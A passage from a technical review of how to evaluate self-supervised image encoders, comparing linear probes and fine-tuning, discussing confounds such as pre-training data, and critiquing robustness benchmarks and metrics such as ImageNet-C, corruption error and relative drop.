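The penalty $\lambda$ can affect a probe's confidence more than its accuracy. Multiplying all of a probe's weights and offsets by 3 changes none of its predicted labels, but if two classes have scores that differ by 1, it raises the probe's confidence from 0.73 to 0.95. Several values of $\lambda$ may give nearly the same accuracy but quite different calibration, so an evaluator who tunes on accuracy alone will choose among them almost arbitrarily.

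Using one fixed $\lambda$ for all encoders isn't fair either. If one encoder's features are ten times larger than another's, its probe needs weights only a tenth as large, so the same $\lambda$ penalises them a hundred times less. It is better to choose $\lambda$ separately for each encoder from the same grid, using held-out labelled images. Erol and colleagues set aside 20% of the labelled training images for this.

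The evidence on regularisation during fine-tuning is mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pre-trained models and tested them on kinds of images absent from the fine-tuning data. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, lowered accuracy on the unseen kind in three datasets that mix photographs with drawings or paintings. It raised accuracy in a fourth, which mixes only photograph collections. They also write that stronger decay improves calibration, but in their appendix they report no clear trend in the same calibration plots. Weight decay is therefore worth tuning and reporting, but it is hard to predict whether increasing it will help or hurt.

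The effect of the random seed depends on the readout. With a positive $\lambda$ and fixed features, the probe's training problem has a single best solution, so a probe trained to convergence gives the same result from any seed. The seed does affect the probe if the evaluator stops training early, randomly crops the training images, or draws a random subset of labels. Fine-tuning can give different results from different seeds even when trained to convergence.

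Naganuma and colleagues ran three fine-tuning seeds for a selection of models and called the effect negligible. That is reasonable for their main conclusions, which rest on large differences between models, but not for close comparisons. On the PACS dataset, with art images held out for testing, ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.19 points on familiar kinds of images and 1.32 points on the art images. On the photograph collections, the standard deviation reached 2.05 points for ResNet-152 on the unseen collection. If two models each vary by 1.32 points and have three runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A one-point lead on shifted data would be indistinguishable from noise, even if the same lead on clean data were reliable.

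### Self-supervised against supervised models, under two readouts

Hesse and colleagues scored each of their 326 models on nine measures. All the models classify images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million training photographs. The study reports each of its three kinds of robustness as accuracy on the altered images divided by clean accuracy:

- Adversarial robustness uses two standard attacks.
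- Corruption robustness uses ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C.
- Out-of-domain robustness combines five datasets of artistic renditions, sketches, stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes.

Class balance is higher when accuracy and average confidence vary less from class to class. Object focus is higher when accuracy falls less on images whose background comes from another class. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape instead of texture. The last three of the nine are clean accuracy, calibration error and the number of parameters.

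Each self-supervised encoder was matched with a supervised network of similar design. Thirteen pairs used linear probes, and 25 used fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k.

| Measure | Supervised | Self-supervised, linear probe | p | Supervised | Self-supervised, fine-tuned | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | < 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.84 | < 0.05 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.20 | 0.10 | < 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 | < 0.05 |
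| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.61 | n.s. | 0.67 | 0.73 | n.s. |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.58 | 0.59 | n.s. | 0.58 | 0.73 | < 0.05 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0047 | 0.0029 | < 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.0045 | n.s. |
| Class balance | 0.81 | 0.78 | < 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | < 0.05 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.88 | < 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.95 | < 0.05 |
| Shape bias | 0.34 | 0.40 | < 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | < 0.2 |
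| Parameters (millions) | 89 | 91 | n.s. | 94 | 95 | n.s. |

"n.s." means that the difference did not reach p < 0.2, the loosest threshold. With 16 comparisons, excluding parameters, about three would pass this threshold by chance if there were no real differences. The six-point loss of clean accuracy under a linear probe passes only this threshold. The gains from fine-tuning in accuracy, adversarial robustness and out-of-domain robustness are much better supported.

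The calibration result for fine-tuned models is weak because the rise from 0.0034 to 0.0045 is not significant and is smaller than the gap between the two supervised groups (0.0047 and 0.0034). The fine-tuned self-supervised models were about as well calibrated as the supervised models in the other half of the table. Linear-probed models were probably better calibrated than their supervised counterparts, while fine-tuned models showed no clear difference.

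The calibration scores from Hesse and colleagues also look deceptively small because they combine the usual ECE with a second error averaged over all 1,000 classes, most of which get almost no probability for any given image. For example, an ECE of 0.05 and a class-averaged error of 0.0004 would combine to about 0.0045. These scores can rank models within this study, but they can't be compared with the ECE values of 0.08 to 0.29 that Bui and Maifeld-Carucci found on CIFAR-10.

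Dividing by clean accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on out-of-domain images. The linear-probed models have a slightly higher out-of-domain ratio than the supervised ones, at 0.59 against 0.58. But their clean accuracy is lower, so their actual accuracy on the drawings and sketches is probably lower too, at very roughly 0.44 against 0.47. The fine-tuned models have both a higher ratio and higher clean accuracy than the supervised ones.

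The p-values deserve some caution because the 13 supervised entries in the linear-probe comparison include repeated networks. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, appears four times because it is the match for several self-supervised encoders. Hesse and colleagues repeat models deliberately, to weight the averages correctly, but a t-test that treats the repeats as independent will overstate the evidence.

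The two comparisons also use different sets of encoders, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning. The linear-probe set consists of masked autoencoders, related models called Hiera, and versions of DINO, while the fine-tuned set also includes newer convolutional networks.

Any linear probe on ImageNet has another problem, because the supervised network learned all its features from ImageNet labels, while the self-supervised one used those labels only in its last layer. An evaluator can avoid this by freezing both encoders and testing them with the same probe on a new labelled dataset.

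Goldblum and colleagues' benchmark gave results similar to Hesse and colleagues' fine-tuned comparison. Self-supervised pre-training typically led to worse calibration, and for every architecture with both versions, the supervised one was easier to attack. Hesse and colleagues' linear probes gave the opposite result for both measures, so a claim that self-supervision makes models "better calibrated" or "more adversarially robust" is incomplete without the readout. The adversarial advantage of fine-tuned self-supervised models also depends on the test, since both groups scored 0.07 when Hesse and colleagues switched to AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

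### Correlations between the measures

Hesse and colleagues also ranked all 326 models on each measure and computed the correlations between the rankings. Clean accuracy correlates with every other measure, with coefficients of 0.72 for object focus, 0.62 for corruption robustness, 0.44 for adversarial robustness and 0.35 for out-of-domain robustness. A more accurate model is usually more robust, but a correlation of 0.35 allows many exceptions.

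Corruption and out-of-domain robustness correlate strongly (0.80). Adversarial robustness is almost uncorrelated with either (0.01 and −0.08, neither significant), so the three kinds of robustness are not a single quality.

Their statements about accuracy and calibration conflict. In one passage they write that accuracy and calibration error are negatively correlated, meaning that more accurate models tend to be better calibrated. In another, they write that calibration error correlates significantly only with out-of-domain robustness, class balance and shape bias. The first statement is correct and the second wrongly leaves out accuracy, since their correlation matrix gives −0.12 for accuracy and calibration error, with p = 0.03, which passes their threshold of 0.05. The conflict has little practical importance, because a rank correlation of −0.12 is so weak that accuracy is nearly useless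 for predicting which of two models is better calibrated. The correlation is positive within convolutional networks and negative within transformers, and neither is significant.

Goldblum and colleagues found a stronger relation on their smaller set, with a correlation of −0.49 between accuracy and ECE. Hesse and colleagues' set contains many more unusual models, which may explain the difference.

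The other calibration correlations are surprising because calibration error rises with out-of-domain robustness (0.25), shape bias (0.24) and class balance (0.49). Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions, may partly explain this. They did very well on out-of-domain robustness and class balance but had a calibration error of 0.0337, against 0.0044 for comparable standard models.

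Part of this may also come from how Hesse and colleagues define class balance. Half of the measure is how little average confidence varies between classes. A model that has low confidence in all its predictions would score well on this half and would also be badly calibrated if it were usually right. Hesse and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### A single score for nine measures

To recommend models, Hesse and colleagues combine the measures into the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy). For each measure $i$, they take a model's value $s_i$, subtract the average $\mu_i$ over the model collection and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The score is the weighted mean of the results:

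$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They flip the sign for calibration error and parameter count, where lower is better, and drop the top and bottom 10% of models when computing the averages and standard deviations. Each kind of robustness gets a weight of 1/3, object focus and shape bias get 1/2 each, and everything else gets 1. A model with a score of 1 is, on weighted average, one standard deviation better than a typical model.

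The top five models all used self-supervised training or semi-supervised training, which mixes labelled and unlabelled images. The best, a fine-tuned masked-image model, EVA02-B/14, scored 1.08. The ranking changed little when Hesse and colleagues recomputed the averages from random sets of 100 models, with the rankings correlating at 0.97.

The score is a reasonable way to make a shortlist but can hide serious weaknesses. The second-placed model, Hiera-B-Plus, scored 1.03 with a calibration error of 0.0130, about three standard deviations worse than average. Its class balance of 0.93, roughly seven standard deviations better than average, more than compensates for this in the score. The model would still be a poor choice for someone who needs trustworthy probabilities, at least without correcting its confidence first. Users can change the score's weights, but only those who know about this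 problem will have reason to.

The score also depends heavily on which tests it includes. When AutoAttack replaced the two simpler attacks, accuracy under attack collapsed for nearly every model except those trained on attacked images. Those few models were then so many standard deviations above average that they took the top five places.

Two popular self-supervised models had similar clean accuracy but differed in robustness and calibration, so the separate measures are worth keeping. DINOv2-B, a successor to DINO, reached a clean accuracy of 0.85 with a linear probe, and a fine-tuned masked autoencoder reached 0.84. DINOv2-B had higher out-of-domain robustness (0.79 against 0.58) and lower calibration error (0.0011 against 0.0049), but lower adversarial robustness (0.12 against 0.25). The models differ in training method, readout and pre-training images, so these figures can help someone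 choose a model but can't be used to identify what caused the differences.

### Pre-training data and other confounds

The amount of pre-training data is probably the most important confound. Hesse and colleagues compared 16 transformers trained on ImageNet-1k with matching ones pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million labelled images. Clean accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.84, the same gain as in the fine-tuned self-supervised comparison. Out-of-domain robustness rose from 0.61 to 0.69, about half the gain in that comparison, and calibration error fell from 0.0046 to 0.0027. More labelled data therefore produces much of the improvement that one might credit to self-supervision, and Hesse and colleagues name larger pre-training sets as a likely reason for it.

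The same confound favoured supervised networks in Goldblum and colleagues' benchmark. They performed best overall, mainly because the available ones had trained on ImageNet-21k. Among models trained on similar amounts of data, self-supervised and vision-language encoders did better at classifying both clean and shifted data.

The source of the pre-training data matters as well as its size. A model pre-trained on sketches has an advantage on a sketch test, so its high score isn't good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar styles. Naganuma and colleagues excluded models pre-trained on web collections of billions of images from their main comparison because those collections might contain the test images. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, so its out-of-domain score might also reflect overlap between its training data and the test.

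The effect of the readout depends on the architecture. Goldblum and colleagues found that transformers gained much more from fine-tuning than convolutional networks did. Changing the readout could therefore reverse a comparison between a self-supervised transformer and a supervised convolutional network, even though each model's pre-training is unchanged.

Image resolution and patch size also need matching. A transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, while DINOv2, with 14-pixel patches, divides it into 256. DINOv2 therefore processes the image at a finer scale and needs more computation, even though the parameter counts are almost equal.

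Training length is hard to separate from the rest of the training recipe. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 standard supervised networks with versions trained by three newer recipes of 600, 300 and 100 epochs. The 600-epoch recipe raised clean accuracy from 0.79 to 0.80 but cut out-of-domain robustness from 0.52 to 0.31. They conclude that longer training harms this kind of robustness, but the 100-epoch recipe did even worse, at 0.27, so something else that the newer recipes share is a more likely cause. Naganuma and colleagues found that networks pre-trained with these recipes often did worse on shifted data after fine-tuning, despite their higher ImageNet accuracy. They suspect the loss function or the optimiser.

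### When self-supervised encoders do worse on shifted data

Naganuma and colleagues found that vision transformers pre-trained with DINO and masked autoencoding were less accurate on shifted data than supervised ones of the same size, and worse calibrated. Hesse and colleagues found that their fine-tuned self-supervised models had much better out-of-domain robustness. Both results can hold despite the apparent conflict, because the studies used different models, tests and fine-tuning.

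The two studies differ most in their baselines. Five of the eight supervised vision transformers in Naganuma and colleagues' study were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, while the public DINO and masked autoencoder models were pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. In Hesse and colleagues' study, the supervised ViT-B/16 used only ImageNet-1k, and the fine-tuned group includes encoders pre-trained on far more data. Goldblum and colleagues' results for a single architecture, ViT-Base, fit both studies, since self-supervised encoders beat supervised ones trained on ImageNet-1k and lost to those trained on ImageNet-21k.

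The tests measure different things. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs and tested the same 1,000 classes in other styles. Naganuma and colleagues moved each model to a new task, such as sorting office objects into 65 classes, and held out one style from that task. They also compared raw accuracy rather than accuracy relative to clean performance.

The short fine-tuning runs may have been unfair to some encoders. Every run had 5,000 steps of 32 images. These 160,000 images amount to at least 20 passes through the PACS training images but less than half a pass through DomainNet, which has nearly 600,000 images. Goldblum and colleagues' recipe uses 100 full passes. If masked autoencoders need long fine-tuning to do well, as their poor linear-probe scores suggest, short runs would hold them back. Naganuma and colleagues did not test longer runs, so this remains a guess. Their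 advice to use large models with large pre-training sets has much better support than any general conclusion about self-supervision, for which they had only five encoders.

### How fine-tuning can damage useful features

Neither study compares a probe with fine-tuning on the same encoders on shifted data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. On average over ten datasets, fine-tuning was 2% more accurate than a linear probe on familiar data and 7% less accurate on shifted data.

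They explain the loss with a simplified network that has two linear layers. The encoder is a matrix $B$, the readout is a vector $v$, and the prediction is $v \cdot Bx$. With a squared loss over training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the gradient for the encoder is

$$\nabla_B = \sum_i (v \cdot Bx_i - y_i)\, v\, x_i^{\top}$$

Every term contains a training input $x_i$, so training changes the encoder only in directions that the training inputs cover. Suppose some ideal readout $v^*$ would work with the pre-trained encoder on all inputs. Fine-tuning starts from a random $v$, so the early errors are large and $B$ changes a lot to compensate. The two layers adapt to each other on the training inputs. An input in a direction that the training data does not cover still gets its old features, but the readout has been fitted to the new ones.

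Starting with a good readout avoids most of the damage, because the errors are then small and the encoder hardly moves. Kumar and colleagues train a linear probe first and start fine-tuning from it. This gave 1% higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10% higher on shifted data. The derivation is an idealisation, because real shifts are never completely outside the training directions. It also assumes good pre-trained features, and fine-tuning can still do better where the features are poor or the shift is small.

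Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, argued that distortion doesn't fully explain the results once evaluators also measure calibration and other safety properties. They added that readouts tend to rely on the simplest features that fit the training labels. A probe can do this too and pass the bias on to later fine-tuning. They proposed modified probes that reduce the problem. For an evaluator, "fine-tuned" therefore covers at least two procedures, depending on whether the new layer started from random weights or from a trained probe.

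### A procedure

The following is a workable default for comparing self-supervised encoders.

1. Run a linear probe on every encoder, and add a nearest-neighbour readout because it costs almost nothing. If people will fine-tune the encoder in practice, or if the claim is about a pre-training method in general, run fine-tuning too, starting from the trained probe. A ranking that changes between readouts is a finding to report, and averaging over the readouts would hide it.

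2. Give each encoder the same search budget. Choose $k$, the probe's $\lambda$, the learning rate and the weight decay on held-out clean images, never on the shifted test data. Use the same image blending and label smoothing for every model, since both affect confidence.

3. Use one seed for a fully converged probe on fixed features and a fixed set of labels. Otherwise use at least five, for fine-tuning and for probes with random label subsets alike. Five runs per model still leave a standard error of about 0.8 points on a difference if each model varies as much as ResNet-50 did on PACS, so a close result needs more.

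4. Separate readout seeds from pre-training seeds. Repeating the probe on one released encoder shows how reliable the score of that encoder is. A claim that one pre-training method beats another needs several encoders trained from scratch with each method, which is affordable on CIFAR-10 and often isn't at the scale of DINOv2.

5. Match the pre-training images, architecture, parameter count, input resolution, patch size and training length as closely as the available models allow. Where the data can't be matched, include two supervised baselines, one with a similar amount of pre-training data and the strongest one available. For ViT-Base, self-supervised encoders fell between two such baselines, and either one alone would have been misleading.

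## Scoring accuracy on corrupted and shifted images

After choosing a readout and a set of models, an evaluator has to choose shifted images and a way to score accuracy on them. Either choice can change which encoder looks more robust.

### Synthetic corruptions

ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test for ImageNet classifiers, applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five severities. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, group the resulting 75 corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. CIFAR-10-C does the same with CIFAR-10 images.

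A corrupted copy of an image keeps the original's label, so these tests take little work to make. Any change in a prediction must come from the corruption, and an evaluator can compare predictions image by image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* that the fall in accuracy equals the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. A 10-point fall could mean new mistakes on 10% of images and no corrections, or new mistakes on 25% and corrections on 15%, which would make the classifier much less predictable.

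Synthetic corruptions may not resemble the distortions real cameras produce. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on photographs that other researchers had recaptured from screens and from prints. For each classifier, they took the images it got right when clean and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class under synthetic corruption. The lowest-ranked 20% contained 67% of the failures on mild screen recaptures and 45% of those on mild print recaptures. When the images were ranked by clean confidence instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%. Synthetic corruptions help predict which images a classifier will fail on, but this result doesn't show whether they rank different classifiers in the right order for real cameras.

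The average score also depends on the choice of corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of faster vision transformers, includes results on ImageNet-C̄, an alternative set of ten corruptions. At the highest severity, one small transformer correctly classified 65.6% of images with Perlin noise, a cloud-like pattern, and 18.0% with inverse sparkles. Swapping a few corruptions could easily change a model's average by more than the difference between two encoders.

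A model may also score well because it was trained on the corruptions used in the test. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the gains from training on specific corruptions don't carry over to unseen ones.

### New photographs and drawings

Other test sets consist of images that people collected. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are attempts to recreate the original test sets by closely following the original procedures. A drop in accuracy on them shows how much a score depends on small details of image collection. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000. Both test whether a classifier still recognises an object without its usual colour and texture.

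Shifted images avoid the artificial look of simulated damage, but they have no severity setting and no matching clean versions. A cartoon dog differs from a photographed one in outline, colour, background and framing all at once, so an evaluator can't trace a loss of accuracy to any one of them. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the clean accuracy used for comparison should come from the same 200. The evaluator should also report whether the classifier chose among 200 labels or all 1,000, since choosing among fewer labels is easier.

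### Generated images with adjustable severity

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2.0 to create realistic shifts that they could increase gradually. Its images differ from ImageNet photographs even before any shift, so they learned a new text embedding for each class to make the images look more like ImageNet. This raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on the unshifted images from 68% to 74%.

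For each class and each shift, they then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's weights. The adapter captures the difference between, say, "dog" and "dog in heavy snow". If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, the shifted generator uses

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

and raising $s$ adds more snow. They switch the adapter on only for the last 75% of the generation steps, so that the layout of the picture is mostly set before the snow arrives.

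A strong adapter can destroy the object in a picture, which makes the picture useless for testing whether a model recognises that object. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filter the pictures with four checks, using two encoders, CLIP (trained on images paired with captions) and DINOv2. Two checks compare the picture with a text description, and two compare its features with those of the unshifted version. They drop a picture that fails at least two checks. On hand-labelled examples, this removed 88% of the bad pictures and 12% of the good ones. A filter using only CLIP's text comparison removed 90% of the bad pictures and 36% of the good ones, and many of the good pictures it removed were the hard ones that a robustness test needs.

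The finished set has 192,168 images of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather. Because the shifts are graded by severity, an evaluator can find a classifier's failure point, the lowest severity at which it gets a given picture wrong. Failures under snow build up gradually, while many failures under the cartoon style appear abruptly at a severity of 1.5, perhaps because ImageNet has a "comic book" class. Rankings can also change with severity. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer beat the other architectures at low severity but did worse than them at high severity, which an average over all severities would have hidden.

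Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data can lead the generator to make changes beyond the intended shift, and that generated pictures differ from real ones. The filter also makes the benchmark a poor test of DINOv2, because it removes some of the pictures whose DINOv2 features changed most. They avoided ImageNet-trained models in the filter for a similar reason.

### Overlap with pre-training data

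A corruption tests how an encoder copes with unfamiliar conditions only if the encoder's pre-training data didn't include that corruption. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C doesn't meet this condition for models trained on web images. They searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, and easily found noisy, blurred and snowy examples. They also found that, in the feature space of a CLIP encoder, ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION, while their replacement, LAION-C, was about 70 units away.

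LAION-C uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. The scores of nine models pre-trained on LAION images varied far more on it than on older tests, with a standard deviation of about 27 points against about 10. Because a wide spread could just mean that the test is hard, Li, Klein and colleagues also checked that the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified. They fine-tuned a large transformer on the distortions, and its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on an effect that redraws the image in bent vertical lines. Since the distortions are so unusual, a model's score on stickers may not predict its accuracy on more common problems such as fog.

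Self-supervised encoders can also encounter the test conditions through their training task. SimCLR trains on blurred crops, so a blur test partly measures how it handles a distortion it was trained to ignore, even if every pre-training photograph was sharp. Li, Klein and colleagues cite evidence that test sets of restyled images also overlap with a LAION collection of 400 million images.

Having seen blur in training is an advantage if the encoder will be used on blurry photographs. But overlap between the training augmentations and the test corruptions weakens the claim that the encoder will work on images with changes nobody has tested.

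### Absolute accuracy, relative drop and corruption error

Let $A_0$ be clean accuracy and $A_{c,s}$ the accuracy under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Absolute shifted accuracy is the average over all corruptions and severities:

$$A_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|S|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{s \in S} A_{c,s}$$

The relative drop is the share of clean accuracy that the shift removes:

$$\Delta = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{shift}}}{A_0}$$

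Hesse and colleagues' robustness ratio equals $1 - \Delta$.

Corruption error compares a model's mistakes with those of a fixed reference model. With error $E = 1 - A$,

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

The evaluator then averages $\text{CE}_c$ over the corruptions. The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. On ImageNet-C the reference is usually AlexNet, a network from 2012, and a score of 0.5 means half as many errors as AlexNet. There is also a relative version, which Dünkel and colleagues use. It subtracts each model's clean error $E_0$ first:

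$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s (E_{c,s} - E_0)}{\sum_s (E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s} - E^{\text{ref}}_0)}$$

These scores can rank encoders differently. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (Zhong et al., 2022) tests frozen vision transformers on altered CIFAR-10 images with a nearest-neighbour readout. Two of the six alterations change the images' brightness, two shuffle square patches of each image, and two shuffle the pixels within each patch. The table uses the supervised transformer as the reference instead of AlexNet, and each alteration has a single severity.

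| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Relative drop | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 96.7% | 76.5% | 20.9% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Masked autoencoder | 77.1% | 61.6% | 20.0% | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| Supervised transformer | 94.2% | 63.8% | 32.3% | 1 | 1 |

The masked autoencoder has a smaller relative drop and a smaller relative corruption error than DINO, so it is more robust by either score. But its clean accuracy is much lower, so it has less accuracy to lose. In the extreme case, a classifier that always predicts "ape" has a relative drop of zero. DINO is more accurate under all six alterations, by 7.5 to 22.6 points, so it is the better choice for altered images, at least with this readout.

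Zhong and colleagues warn that the relative drop becomes unreliable when clean accuracies differ too much, and they tried to compare models with similar ones. Absolute shifted accuracy is the most useful of these scores for choosing an encoder. The relative drop is better for testing whether a training method preserves its clean accuracy under shift, but only among encoders with similar clean accuracy. Effective robustness accounts for differences in clean accuracy more directly, by measuring shifted accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

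### Altered images at test time and in pre-training

In their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues tested frozen ResNet-50 encoders pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, two with labels and nine with methods that match crops, which they call contrastive. They used five datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and one each of everyday objects, cars and aircraft), each altered in six ways. The two supervised encoders' accuracy fell by a relative average of 39.8% and 40.7%. All nine contrastive encoders lost less, between 32.8% and 36.5%.

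The accuracies behind three of these drops are less favourable to the contrastive encoders. All figures are averages over the five datasets.

| Encoder | Relative drop | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.8% | 63.0% | 39.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 34.7% | 60.9% | 41.0% |
| MoCo v2, less accurate version | 32.8% | 53.3% | 36.4% |

Barlow Twins, which matches crops without using negative examples, scores only 1.3 points higher on altered images. The less accurate version of MoCo v2, a method related to SimCLR, has the smallest relative drop of all eleven encoders but still scores lower on altered images than the supervised encoder.

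It also matters whether Zhong and colleagues altered only the test images or the labelled reference images too. They don't say outright, but they very probably altered both, because they describe applying one fixed transformation to the entire dataset. When they repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, a supervised ResNet-50 reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 images whose 64 small patches were out of order, against 96.7% on normal images. A network fine-tuned only on normal images would be very unlikely to score that high on the reordered ones.

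If the readout was trained on labelled examples of every alteration, the test measures how much class information a frozen encoder still extracts from altered images. ImageNet-C normally measures how well a classifier trained on clean images handles corruptions it has not seen in training. The contrastive advantage in Zhong and colleagues' results may not carry over to that setting.

After fine-tuning, most contrastive encoders still had smaller drops than the supervised one, but Barlow Twins went from a smaller drop than the supervised encoder to a larger one (28.7% against 26.1%). Part of this change may be due to the two networks having different optimisers.

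Zhong and colleagues then altered the pre-training images instead, and evaluated each encoder on images altered in the same way. Contrastive training lost more accuracy than supervised training. On CIFAR-10, the average relative drop was 16.7% for supervised training, 20.3% for MoCo v2 and 25.2% for DINO. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they report 28.0% for MoCo v2 and 6.65% for supervised training. The 6.65% looks like an error, because the eight supervised drops in the same table average 11.0%, but that is still well below the drop for MoCo v2.

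The suspected cause of MoCo v2's weakness on shuffled images was its random crops. A crop of a normal photograph still looks like a photograph, but a crop of a shuffled image contains a jumble that varies from crop to crop. When the images were cropped before they were shuffled, MoCo v2's average drop over four kinds of shuffling fell from about 22% to 6%, slightly below the 7.8% for supervised training under the same order. This is good evidence that the shuffling hurt MoCo v2 by interfering with the crops, and a practical reason to check whether the training task suits any unusual property of the images.

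Some changes affect the make-up of the pre-training set but leave the individual images recognisable. Replacing the CIFAR-10 training images with generated ones reduced the accuracy of MoCo v2 by 0.9% and that of supervised training by 7.7%. Making some classes much rarer than others reduced accuracy by 0.7% and 3.2%, respectively. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* describes the same pattern for rare classes. With the unbalanced data, however, MoCo v2 still had lower absolute accuracy than supervised training, at 32.1% compared with 44.9%.

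Zhong and colleagues think that contrastive encoders hold up better at test time because they spread images of the same class further apart, while supervised training squeezes each class together and may discard useful detail. To test this, they added a small term to a supervised loss to reward spreading the features out. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 94.2%, and accuracy on images with shuffled patches rose from 39.7% to 44.3%. Rewarding the opposite raised clean accuracy to 94.6% and lowered accuracy on the shuffled images to 37.9%. These results fit their explanation, but they come from one small network on one dataset.

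### Retraining the probe on shifted data

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, explicitly measured the effect of fitting the readout to shifted data. They compared eight training methods: supervised learning, three that match crops (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), and four autoencoders, which learn to compress an image and reconstruct it. They trained each encoder $f$ only on the original data, then froze it and fitted two linear probes, $c_i$ on the original data and $c_o$ on a small amount of labelled shifted data. For the real-world datasets, they fitted $c_o$ on 10% of the shifted test set.

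They define two quantities from these probes:

$$\text{head bias} = \text{acc}_o(f, c_o) - \text{acc}_o(f, c_i)$$

$$\text{shift sensitivity} = \text{acc}_i(f, c_i) - \text{acc}_o(f, c_o)$$

Here $\text{acc}_i$ is accuracy on original data and $\text{acc}_o$ is accuracy on shifted data. The head bias is the accuracy gained on shifted data by retraining the probe. The head bias and the drop that remains after retraining add up to the ordinary accuracy drop. Shi and colleagues call this sum "effective robustness", but most researchers use the term differently.

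One artificial test joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training data, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane, so the digit alone predicts the label. The shifted data pairs digits and photographs at random, and the task is to classify the photograph. Another artificial test, CdSprites, ties the colour of a simple shape to its outline during training and then breaks the link. The real-world tests are Camelyon17, where the task is detecting breast cancer in tissue scans from a new hospital, and FMoW, where it is identifying the type of building or land use in satellite images. FMoW accuracy is reported for the worst-performing region.

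The table gives accuracy on shifted data, first with the ordinary probe and then with the retrained one.

| Test | Crop matching | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph beside a digit | 51.3 → 86.1 | 50.6 → 79.9 | 50.7 → 51.5 |
| Shape in CdSprites | 33.4 → 82.7 | 33.4 → 52.5 | 33.3 → 44.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 81.0 → 89.8 | 55.2 → 86.9 | 79.4 → 86.8 |
| FMoW, worst region | 22.3 → 29.6 | 15.5 → 22.8 | 28.7 → 35.6 |

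In the artificial tests, probes trained on the original data scored at chance with every encoder. Crop-matching encoders had learned about the photograph and the shape, but these probes ignored that information because the digit or the colour was enough to predict the label. The supervised encoder had mostly not learned it, so a new probe could recover little. The self-supervised advantage is large, but a user only gets it by labelling some shifted images and retraining the probe.

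On the real data the methods are much closer. Crop matching leads by 3 points on Camelyon17 and trails by 6 on FMoW. Shi and colleagues emphasise that supervised learning has a shift sensitivity of 37.7 points on FMoW, against 9.1 for crop matching. But the supervised model's accuracy on the original data is about 73%, against about 39% for the crop-matching models, so it is still more accurate after the shift despite its larger drop. The scores for DINO and the masked autoencoder conflict in the same way.

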